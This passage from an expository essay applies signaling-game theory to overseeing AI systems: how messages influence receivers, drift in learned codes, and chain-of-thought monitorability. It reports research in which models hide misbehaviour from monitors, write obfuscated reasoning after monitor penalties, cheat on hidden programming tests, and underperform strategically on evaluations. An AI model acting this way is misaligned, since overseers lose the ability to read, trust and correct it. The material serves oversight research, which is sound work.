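Most of the measures that Lowe and colleagues found in the literature were of this type, and none involves the receiver. Such measures miss a distinction that Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville draw in *Signals that make a Difference*, between the information that a signal carries about an act and the information that flows to the act, which requires a causal path. Suppose the assistant sends its principal a perfectly accurate tag and also writes the tag to a log that the principal never opens. If sound and faulty changes are equally common and the principal follows the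 tags, the log entry carries 1 bit about the principal's act, as much as the tag does. An overseer could use the log to predict what the principal will do, but altering the log entry would not change the act, whereas altering the tag would.

### Does the message change what the receiver does?

Positive listening means that the receiver behaves differently when it gets a different message. To measure it, Lowe and colleagues keep everything else the receiver sees fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and record how the probabilities of its acts change. They call the result the causal influence of communication:

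CIC = Σ p(m) p(a | o, m) log₂ [p(a | o, m) / p(a | o)].

Here a is the receiver's act, o is whatever else the receiver sees, and p(a | o) is the probability of the act averaged over the messages. The final score is an average over many situations.

Measuring how a message affects the principal's acts requires holding the situation fixed. Suppose a blue tag means that a software change alters the file format. For releases that introduce a new format, the principal accepts blue changes and sends back yellow ones. For all other releases, the principal does the opposite. If both kinds of release are equally common, the principal accepts half the blue changes and half the yellow ones overall, so the tags and acts share 0 bits of information. But within either kind of release, switching the tag always switches the act, so the causal influence is 1 bit.

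Lowe and colleagues then trained pairs of networks that signaled without listening. They exchanged messages, then each chose an act, and a payoff table determined their rewards. The researchers drew new payoffs at random every round and showed them to both networks. The messages seemed meaningful. With two acts to choose from, speaker consistency was 0.19, compared with 0.001 for random messages, and one network clearly signaled what it was about to do.

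The researchers next repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the messages could not help. The table shows speaker consistency for this and other variations.

| Training | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets random messages instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
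| Separate networks for messages and acts | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The relationship between messages and acts was a by-product of each network using the same internal layers to choose both. Those layers learned to sort situations by the act they called for, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different messages for different acts. With separate networks for acts and messages, most of the relationship disappeared, but rewards hardly changed.

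The causal measure showed that changing the message had almost no effect on the other network's act in 89% of games with two acts and nearly all games with eight. The published scores for four possible messages never fall below 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, although the formula gives zero when messages have no effect. After subtracting this apparent offset, the average influence with two acts was only 0.022. The messages were of little use to the networks, which could predict each other's acts about as well from the payoff table alone as from the table and the message together.

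Lowe and colleagues suspect this failure can occur whenever one network shares layers between its messages and its actions, though they don't claim it is common. It is less of a concern in simple reference games, where the receiver can find the target only by using the message. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that researchers need to check for it in more complex settings, where agents can also do well without communicating.

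A higher reward is useful evidence, but it can mislead. If agents trained with a channel do better than agents trained without one, the channel probably matters. Cutting the channel after training is a worse test, because networks often fail on unfamiliar input, even when the lost messages contained nothing useful. Garrido-Merchán warns that a better result alone doesn't show that the messages are informative. Two people who keep editing the same file at the same time could use a random message as a coin toss to decide who goes first. They would work better together, though the message would tell them nothing about the file.

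### Which situations does the message make more likely?

Neither test identifies what a message is about. Brian Skyrms's account of content does this by listing how much the message changes the probability of each state. For a message m and states s₁ to sₙ, the content is the list

⟨log₂ [P(s₁ | m) / P(s₁)], …, log₂ [P(sₙ | m) / P(sₙ)]⟩.

A positive entry means the message makes a state more likely, a negative entry means it makes the state less likely, and −∞ means it rules the state out.

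In the customer-records code, ordinary changes, records changes and faulty changes each start with a probability of one third. A blue tag raises the first two to one half and rules out the third, so its content is ⟨0.58, 0.58, −∞⟩. A yellow tag's content is ⟨−∞, −∞, 1.58⟩. Blue therefore means "ordinary or records", and its two equal entries show which situations the code merges, which the average of 0.92 bits did not show. In *The flow of information in signaling games*, Skyrms presents such content as a generalization of what philosophers call a proposition. The same calculation with acts in place of states gives the tag's content about the principal's response.

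This account makes it hard for a signal to be false. If the assistant starts putting blue tags on a few faulty changes, the −∞ becomes a finite negative number, and the content of "blue" expands to include the mistakes. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that Skyrms's account therefore can't explain misrepresentation. Birch instead proposes defining a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium where different states get different signals. An occasional blue tag on a faulty change would then be false, because blue would mean "sound" at that equilibrium.

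Birch's proposal handles errors in a code but not a settled shift in meaning. If "tested" has come to track size perfectly, the nearest separating code is the one already in use, so the label counts as true of every small change, tested or not. To detect the shift, an overseer has to compare the label's content with the agreed reading, which neither account includes.

### Networks that succeed without the concepts

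In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a game in which a sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. Only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver had to use that symbol to pick the target. A network already trained to recognize objects first converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and each player turned that list into its own representation. The two photographs always showed different kinds of object, so one would expect the symbols to stand for kinds of object.

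To check this, Bouchacourt and Baroni compared which photographs each network treated as similar. They calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs in the sender's representation and in the receiver's, then measured the correlation between the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 would mean that both networks ranked all the pairs in the same order. In the 96 of 100 runs where the networks learned to communicate, their average score with each other was 0.98, but their score with the original image data was only 0.33. In the four runs that failed, the networks stayed closer to the images (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver) but agreed with each other much less.

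Some of the changes were extreme. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the image data to −0.27 in the sender's representation, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Photographs of the same kind of object became less alike on average, so the players had not just stopped distinguishing between objects of the same kind.

Players trained on photographs could also communicate about random noise. They picked the right one of two noise inputs 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a harder version, meant to encourage real concepts, the players saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the best pair still scored 87% on noise.

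*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that such players compute something like a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that ignores what the picture shows. The similarity scores fit this explanation, but the noise result is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because a sender that signaled which of two inputs looked more like an animal could also succeed on noise. Two random inputs would rarely resemble an animal equally.

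Bouchacourt and Baroni also found that the symbol nearly always changed when they switched which of the two noise inputs was the target, and concluded that the sender was comparing the inputs, not naming them. But a sender that named its target would also change its symbol. Keeping the target the same and replacing the other input would be a better test.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), a team at Leiden University and the University of Kent, repeated the experiment with newer image features in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*. They found the same pattern, with the two networks' representations growing more alike while moving away from the images. Kouwenhoven (2025), in *Collaborative meaning-making*, reports that this happened with all three image models and every vocabulary size and message length tested. Larger vocabularies reduced the drift from the images.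 The drift was greatest with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which is surprising because one might expect features learned from captions to keep the two networks closest to human concepts.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues could prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the training:

penalty = (1 − R_SL) + (1 − R_SI) + (1 − R_LI),

where each R is a similarity score between two of the sender (S), the listener (L) and the images (I). The players stayed close to the images and communicated just as well. They still did better than chance on noise, which supports the doubt about that test. An overseer could use the same scores as a warning, but only with access to the internals of both parties, which is impossible when one of them is a person.

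### Do separate parts make a message readable?

A compositional code, like the shared codebook that gave the response to each signal in turn, would greatly help an overseer. If messages describe six facts with four possible values each, the overseer needs a dictionary of only 24 entries for a compositional code, but 4,096 for a code with an unrelated message for every combination.

The usual score is topographic similarity, which is high when similar situations get similar messages:

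TopSim = correlation between d(sᵢ, sⱼ) and d(mᵢ, mⱼ) over all pairs,

where d(sᵢ, sⱼ) is the distance between two situations and d(mᵢ, mⱼ) is the distance between their messages. Suppose each software change is sound or faulty and small or large, and the assistant attaches two tags. If one tag gives soundness and the other gives size, changes that differ in one fact get messages that differ in one tag, and the score is 1. Now suppose the second tag is blue for small sound changes and large faulty ones, and yellow for the rest. The two tags together still identify every change, but the score falls to −0.5. In this small game the score separates the codes perfectly. The eight codes that Chen found to have readable parts all score 1, and the other sixteen all score −0.5.

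A score of 1 still leaves eight possible codes, so a reader has to learn which tag stands for which fact and what each color means. With photographs, the score is also harder to interpret. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the score and the similarity of the two networks' representations, so a high score may partly reflect how closely the networks have adapted to each other. Higher scores went with better performance on new photographs of the same type. But the penalty raised the score without helping the players on pairs that show the same things in different relationships, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Compositional messages should help most with these pairs.

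The receiver may also ignore the structure that an overseer sees in a message. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional understanding in signaling games*, illustrates this with the example of a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender names the garment and another names the color. In the standard urn model, the receiver has a separate urn for each complete message, so it learns "red dress" as a unit. If the second sender replaces "red" with "rouge", the receiver has no urn for "rouge dress" and can only guess, even though it has seen "dress" thousands of times.

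The amount of information lost shows whether the receiver understood the parts of each message. Each complete message originally carried 2 bits, and half the messages contained "red". A receiver that understood the parts would still get 1 bit from "rouge dress", so it would lose half a bit on average. The standard receiver gets no information from "rouge dress", so it loses 1 bit on average. In *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, LaCroix takes this kind of result to show that syntax alone can't produce compositional signals in these games.

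Freeborn agrees about the standard receiver but blames the way it stores what it learns. One alternative receiver has an urn of balls for each word. If it chose in proportion to the total number of balls for each option, it would respond to "red" and "dress" by picking the red dress only half the time, because "red" also supports the red suit and "dress" also supports the blue dress. Freeborn therefore makes the receiver strongly favor the option with the most support. Another receiver learns from whole messages and their parts together. It can still interpret "dress" if it treats the unknown word as independent of the familiar one. Both receivers lose only about half a bit of information when "rouge" appears.

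In comparable experiments, people seem to use the parts of messages, and large neural networks can too, so the standard urn model is a poor guide to what a modern assistant does. But the replacement test would work on any receiver. If changing one word of a message destroys the information in the other words, an overseer who reads the message word by word understands it differently from the receiver.

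### Extracting the rules automatically

Someone can build a dictionary by hand for a small code, but this quickly becomes impractical. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automated part of the work for networks that played a picture-guessing game. Their program needs images with labeled attributes, such as shape or color. It works in four steps:

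1. Group the messages by the value of one attribute, for example all those about images with filled shapes.
2. Find positions in the message where the symbol never varies within a group.
3. Record symbols that vary together as a combination.
4. Discard positions that are the same in every group, since they distinguish nothing.

The researchers first used simple drawings of two shapes, drawn from five kinds and arranged in one of four relative positions. For one set of speakers, seven of the ten symbols in a message never changed, and the other three followed rules. For example, if both shapes were empty squares or both were crosses, the first two of the three symbols were 12 and 10. The sequence 10-10-10 indicated two different filled shapes but not which was which. No rule concerned the shapes' relative position. Listeners found the right picture only 24% of the time, so the messages may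 have left out the position.

The best communicators in the study by Vanderplaetse and colleagues were also the hardest to interpret. With photographs of people, animals and round objects, listeners were right about 95% of the time, but the compositionality scores were close to zero. The program found between 12 and 25 rules per speaker. For at least one speaker, though, each rule just linked a whole sequence of symbols to one value, such as skateboarding, which is more like a phrase book than a grammar. The researchers acknowledge that the program may struggle with such codes.

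The program can relate messages only to attributes that people have labeled. If a symbol tracked a photograph's brightness but nobody had recorded brightness, no rule would include it. For the drawings, the researchers also discarded any message that made up less than 15% of a speaker's messages about the same combination of shapes. This removes noise, but an assistant's rare messages may be the ones its overseer most needs to understand. The program analyzes only what speakers send, so its rules describe positive signaling but not what listeners do with each pattern.

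### Why a translation may fail in a new situation

All these methods fit a reading to situations that someone has already observed or set up, and two codes can match in all of those situations but differ in the next one. Suppose an overseer has a log of 300 changes in which the tests ran on every small change and on no large one. The label "tested" could mean that the tests ran or that the change is small. Both readings fit every entry, and the label's mutual information and content are the same under both. However many similar entries are added, the overseer can't tell which reading is right without a case where they differ, such as a small change that skipped the tests.

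A long record without exceptions doesn't rule out rare ones. An interpretation that fails for 1% of messages still has about a 5% chance of fitting all 300 in a sample of 300 independent messages. This calculation also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, which may not be true of a new project or a new kind of fault.

Experiments on the receiver help somewhat, because an overseer can pair messages with situations where they have never occurred. These experiments show how the receiver would respond, but not when the sender would use the message. The trained partners may also fail to extend their code reliably to new situations. In the game that Bouchacourt and Baroni studied, players trained on identical photographs succeeded 100% of the time on new photographs, but only 72% of the time when each player saw a different photograph of the same two kinds of object.

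## Does a model's written reasoning stay readable to the people who check it?

Much of the reasoning that models write is still easy to follow, but training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep it readable. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves the people who check them with no reasoning to read.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers read it, or have another model read it, to find out what the first model is about to do and why.

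### A reader whose understanding earns no reward

Suppose an assistant reviews each software change by writing a few lines of reasoning and then "accept" or "send back", and its training rewards correct verdicts. In signaling-game terms, the assistant is the sender when it writes a line and the receiver when it continues from that line. The principal can also read the line, but only as an onlooker. In the game with colored tags, the principal was the receiver, so misreading a tag led to a wrong act and a lower payoff for both. Here, if the principal misreads a line of reasoning, the assistant still gives the same verdict and earns the same reward.

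The assistant could therefore start writing "tested" for small changes, and respond to the word accordingly, without penalty. Two networks that train together can drift in the same way. Here the same network writes and reads the word, so a single training step can change both how it uses the word and how it responds to it.

The assistant also needs the text less than an ordinary receiver would, because when it writes its verdict it can still see the software change and draw on its internal calculations from earlier steps. The verdict may not depend on the text at all. Similarly, the networks that Lowe and colleagues trained could see the payoff table and had little use for each other's messages.

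Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe the problem as one of transfer between tasks. Training shapes the reasoning to produce a high-scoring answer, and a monitor then uses that reasoning to predict what the answer will be like. The prediction works only if the reasoning happens to retain the information the monitor needs.

### Three different failures

An overseer could fail to learn why the assistant accepted a change for three reasons:

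- **Illegible text:** the assistant writes something that a person can't follow.
- **Unfaithful text:** it writes "the tests ran, so accept", but it would have accepted any change that small.
- **Unwritten reasoning:** it writes only "accept".

Illegible and unfaithful text are both failures of a convention. People can't interpret an illegible code, though it may still work well for the assistant. Unfaithful text isn't grounded, because its ordinary meaning doesn't match the assistant's actual reasoning. Reasoning that the assistant doesn't write down involves no convention, because there is no signal to interpret.

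*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) shows why one score can't cover legibility, coverage and faithfulness. It rates legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Unwritten reasoning lowers the coverage score. But a tidy, false argument could score well on both, and the study leaves faithfulness to separate tests.

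The failures can also be hard to tell apart. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as depending on a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. One failure can trigger several indicators, so the framework treats the earliest broken condition as the point where monitoring first failed.

### Odd wording after reinforcement learning

Models' reasoning stays in English mainly because they first learn from an enormous amount of human text. A model that already writes and reads "tested" in the ordinary sense gains nothing by changing only how it writes the word or only how it reads it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned that this protection could weaken as reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of a model's training relative to human text.

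Some reasoning has become very strange, such as when OpenAI's o3 model wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the online discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, one contributor doubts that this is a more efficient code than English, since it repeats a word for no obvious reason, and compares it to language drift, since nothing rewarded a humanlike style. The discussion also compares some reasoning to personal notes, which can look illegible but still be useful to the person who wrote them.

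These explanations predict different results if the phrase is replaced with other words. The answer should stay the same if the phrase is a leftover habit, but get worse if it works like a note. We can't tell from the phrase alone which explanation is right, and a repeated word might also help by giving the model extra steps of computation.

Training can reinforce gibberish even if it does nothing useful. *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought* quotes a Meta report on a code-writing model, according to which gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can become more common later, when some attempts that contain it succeed, especially on software engineering tasks. The urn learners had the same weakness, because a success added a ball for whatever tag the assistant had drawn.

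Developers can reward readable wording directly. DeepSeek's R1 model tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly lowered performance. Like the fluency reward in the translation game, it controls which words the model uses but not what they stand for.

A familiar word can also become much more common during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the reasoning of a related model, R1-Zero, and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The paper interprets this as growing reflection, which may be right, but the counts don't show whether the model still goes back and checks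 something when it writes "wait".

These examples show what can happen, but not how often. Broader tests in late 2025 were more reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how well monitors could use the reasoning, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes cases where reinforcement learning improves monitorability without being designed to. Both results are compatible with Sullivan and Koller's proof that rewards for correct answers put no limit on drift, because the proof doesn't predict how far any particular model will drift.

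Readability also depends on the reader. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that models increasingly read one another's reasoning, to monitor it or to learn from it. A weaker model may not be able to follow text that a stronger one can.

### Plain English that hides the reasons

Trying to train bad reasoning away can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. OpenAI showed in 2025 that when a model is penalized for reasoning that a monitor flags, it may keep misbehaving but write reasoning in which the monitor can't detect the misbehavior. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a similar problem can arise in two ways even when training grades only the model's outputs. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning as well. Second, because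 each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a slower version of this pressure. Developers may use a monitor to find tasks where models cheat, then fix those tasks before the next training run. The remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the reasoning didn't reveal.

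Anwar and colleagues tried to make the text more informative without showing it to a monitor during training. For each prompt x, the model writes n samples, each with reasoning z and an output o. The reward for sample i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to an output and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high when a sample's own reasoning makes its output much more likely than the other samples' reasoning does. Averaged over many samples, it estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output for a given prompt.

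Suppose the assistant reviews one change twice. It accepts with probability 90% after writing "the tests ran" and 10% after writing "the tests didn't run", so its average probability of accepting is 50%. If it accepts after writing "the tests ran", the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. But, as with the swapped tags, an assistant that used the two sentences in reverse would get the same reward.

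Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model's response to a given piece of reasoning can move from what it was before this training. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, which for a single response is

Σ (new probability)² / (old probability) − 1.

Reversing the two sentences would give 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 − 1, or about 7.1, which is well above the limits of between 0.4 and 1 in the main experiments. In signaling-game terms, the limit holds the receiver's rule nearly fixed, much as a frozen listener does, but the sender's rule can still change. The assistant could write "the tests ran" about small, untested changes and then accept them without breaking the limit. The text would reliably indicate the verdict (Lewis's signal-to) but could be a false report about the tests (his signal-that). The limit would also preserve any private usage the model had already learned.

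The method was tested on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. The model often wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning concealed this from a monitor. The table shows how a fixed monitor performed after the model was trained further.

| Further training | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, no limit | 54.5% | 20.1% |
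| Same reward, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Longer text explains little of the improvement. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model just for writing more, it wrote about as much as it did under the full method, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. Even with the full method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

A model's score can improve without the model becoming more open about the same behavior. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model exposes what it was already doing, from replacement, where it changes both its reasoning and its behavior. The reward favors neither, but they report that the gains came with more faithful reasoning.

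### Reasoning that a model can leave out

Training a model for brevity leads it to leave some of its reasoning unwritten. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions only, rewarding it for reaching correct answers with less text. They then had another language model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, and combined the two ratings by taking the square root of their product.

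| Questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Competition mathematics | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Exams in many subjects | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The declines were small, but they also appeared in subjects the training hadn't included. The researchers describe the damage mainly as lost coverage. Their method recovered 56% of the loss on science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

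A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is harder to check, because its answer can be correct even when its text is short or irrelevant. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how this ability changes as developers build a model, comparing the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. The paper used two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like.

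Reasoning without a chain of thought improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and with some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is a main aim of pretraining, so ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without a chain of thought, and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

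The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning is less settled. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more post-training and longer thinking. The company took this as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control, so the earlier trend isn't a dependable safeguard.

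Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. A model that can work without written reasoning, or disguise it, may not do either, so this conclusion doesn't contradict the 2025 finding that reinforcement learning had done little harm up to then. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

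### Distinctions with no human equivalent

Even a model that tried to write down all its reasoning might lack the words for some of it. *Xeno-Interpretability*, from September 2026, argues that models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

The formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Each way of dividing a network's internal states into two groups is a possible distinction. If there are infinitely many states, there are more distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions have no description. Real networks have finitely many states, but N states still allow 2ᴺ distinctions. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ distinctions, most of them far too complicated to describe in practice.

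This argument shows very little about models in particular, because it also applies to a panel of ten light switches. The paper accepts that most of these divisions are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any that people can't interpret. It proposes looking for an internal pattern that recurs across contexts, changes the model's behavior when researchers alter it, and has no stable description in human terms. One hypothetical example is a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. The phrase "violated expectation" would describe this pattern only roughly.

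The paper gives no confirmed example. It argues that researchers usually start from human concepts, such as refusal or deception, and look for them inside the model, so they would tend to miss any others. That is a good reason not to treat the lack of examples as strong evidence against the idea, but it isn't evidence for the idea. The paper also acknowledges that models trained mostly on human text should share many human categories.

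The hardest requirement to test is that a pattern have no stable description, because researchers may not have found the right one. An observer who found no good label for the ground squirrels' calls might have overlooked urgency, a familiar concept. Strange wording in a model's reasoning is also weak evidence, because o3's odd phrases could be leftover habits with no meaning. And a model that makes a distinction humans don't make might use the nearest English word for it, so its reasoning would be easy to read but misleading.

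## How should a learned channel be overseen?

An overseer should test a learned channel separately on each kind of situation it has to report, because a good average can hide complete failure on a rare one. Suppose an assistant reports on a computer system that is normal 90% of the time and should be left alone, slightly faulty 8% of the time and needs a minor fix, and seriously faulty 2% of the time and should be shut down. The assistant writes "fine" when the system is normal and "faulty" when it has either fault. The principal leaves the system alone when the report reads "fine" and applies the minor fix when it reads "faulty". The principal then acts correctly 98% of the time but never shuts down a seriously faulty system.

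This assistant and principal take the right action 98% of the time. The reports remove 0.47 of the 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the system's state, or 87%. Yet the assistant never tells the principal that a fault is grave, and the principal applies the wrong remedy to every grave fault.

A different code might report grave faults correctly but call slight ones "fine". It would succeed only 92% of the time and carry only 26% of the information. But suppose a mishandled slight fault costs $1,000 and a mishandled grave one costs $100,000. The overseer can then compare the codes by their expected loss per report:

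expected loss = Σ P(s) × (failure rate in state s) × (cost of a failure in s).

The first code loses 0.02 × $100,000, or $2,000 per report, and the second loses 0.08 × $1,000, or $80. The second code is 25 times cheaper, even though it has a lower success rate and carries less information. An overseer needs the success rate in each state and the cost of each kind of failure to make this comparison. From the content measures described earlier, the overseer could learn that "faulty" covers two states, but not that merging them is expensive.

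### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plant cases whose true state the overseer knows | States that the channel merges or never reports | States that nobody thought to plant |
| Alter a message before it reaches the principal | Messages that the principal ignores or misreads | Messages that the assistant never sends |
| Show the messages to a fresh receiver who knows only the agreed reading | Drift and private codes | Distinctions that the receiver's task doesn't require |
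| Retest after either side changes | Mismatches that an update introduced | Gradual change between tests |

Planting grave faults lets an overseer find misses sooner than waiting for faults to occur naturally. The merged code fails on the first planted grave fault. If the assistant missed only one grave fault in ten, the overseer would need to plant 29 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. At the natural rate, 29 grave faults would take about 1,450 reports to appear.

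The overseer also has to know the true state, because the same visible result can have several causes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because many different bugs produced the same output and the feedback couldn't show where the bug was.

An overseer can test how the principal responds to the code by altering the assistant's messages. During a drill, the overseer could change "faulty" to "gravely faulty" and see whether the principal shuts the system down. If the principal applies the usual minor fix out of habit, teaching the assistant to say "gravely faulty" won't help.

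For the third check, a colleague who knows English but not the pair's history could read the reports and say what to do. If the colleague does worse than the principal, the pair may be relying on a private code, as the networks did with the caption about Mike's hat. The colleague should have to tell a slight fault from a serious one, because anyone can tell "fine" from "faulty", and a good result on an easy task means less.

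People's habits change too, so a new principal is as good a reason to retest as a new version of the assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the reviewers themselves. Reviewers would reconstruct what happened in a sample of finished jobs, why it happened and where someone could have stepped in, and the organization would measure their accuracy, speed and confidence. It also advises keeping the scores from such monitoring out of the agents' training rewards, so that agents don't learn to evade oversight.

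### Certifying words one at a time

Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, turned this kind of testing into a formal protocol for pairs of AI agents. In their example, one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the first means any concern and the second means only severe ones, both will believe they are following the same policy. The protocol draws on Quine, whose doubts about convention Lewis had set out to answer. It treats a word's meaning for an agent as the set of events to which the agent would or wouldn't apply it. Certification takes four steps:

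1. Show both agents the same events and ask whether the word applies. Each answers yes, no or neutral.
2. Record the answers in a public ledger that nobody can alter afterwards.
3. Take the k events on which both agents answered yes or no, and count the c contradictions among them.
4. Certify the word if the contradiction rate is low enough and the agents gave enough definite answers.

Since a small sample might look good by luck, the protocol uses an upper confidence bound on the contradiction rate. With p = c/k, the bound is

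u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. A word passes if u is no higher than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it needs 52 comparisons without a contradiction, or 87 with one. The formula is an approximation and slightly lenient here. A word with a true contradiction rate of 5% would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction 6.9% of the time. An exact calculation would require 59 comparisons to bring that chance under 5%.

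The agents then use only certified words for decisions they must agree on, and keep the rest for exploration and low-stakes messages. The guarantee covers each word separately, so if a decision depended on three words, each with a contradiction rate of 5%, the agents could disagree on up to 15% of cases.

Schoenegger and colleagues first tested the protocol on simulated agents with six color words. Random noise made 5% of the answers neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

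| How far the agents' meanings differed | Disagreement with all words | Disagreement with certified words | Average number of words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| On some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| At random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Certification reduced disagreement by 72% in the second row and 96% in the third. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because the protocol certified nothing in 95 of that row's 100 runs. Certifying nothing is correct when agents have no shared meanings, but it leaves them unable to talk about anything important. Even agents with identical meanings lost more than a third of their vocabulary.

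A test with language models produced a smaller reduction in disagreement. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Qwen model on differently labeled examples of content moderation, then tested six words. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, a reduction of 51%, but the pair lost "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator can hardly work without. The final comparison used only 50 events, so the 2.6% reflects at most two or three contradictions.

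Certificates can go out of date when a model or its work changes. In one simulation, the researchers changed one agent's use of a word partway through. Disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6% when nobody retested them. Recertification, which repeats the test on fresh events, removed the changed word and brought disagreement back to about 2%. It also reduced the average certified vocabulary from 4.4 words to 3.5.

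Renegotiation then brought it back up to 4.0. In this step, the agent that has given more definite answers about a word sets its meaning, the other agent adopts that meaning, and both take the test again. The rule is a poor fit for overseeing an assistant, where the principal's meaning should normally take priority. An assistant can give thousands of definite answers while its principal hesitates over a few dozen, so the principal would have to adopt the assistant's meaning.

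Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol covers only two agents at a time and only single words, so agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". They also acknowledge that it relies on agents answering honestly during the test. An agent could pretend to agree and use the word differently later, but the researchers think current systems probably can't do the planning this requires. That seems too optimistic, given that models have already underperformed strategically on evaluations. The researchers suggest unannounced tests for more capable agents.

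A more important problem for an overseer is that the protocol measures whether the agents agree with each other, so two agents that both misuse "tested" to describe small changes would pass perfectly. One of the two parties should therefore be the principal, or someone else who uses the word in its agreed sense.

The contradiction rate is also an average over events, so it can be low even when the agents contradict each other on every rare fault. Suppose the agents judge the phrase "gravely faulty" on 400 ordinary reports, eight of which concern grave faults. They contradict each other on all eight and agree that the phrase doesn't apply to the other 392. The upper bound on the contradiction rate is then 3.5%, so the phrase passes at a threshold of 5%. To catch this, the overseer has to include many grave faults among the test events and calculate a separate rate for them.

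### How messages affect whether the assistant asks

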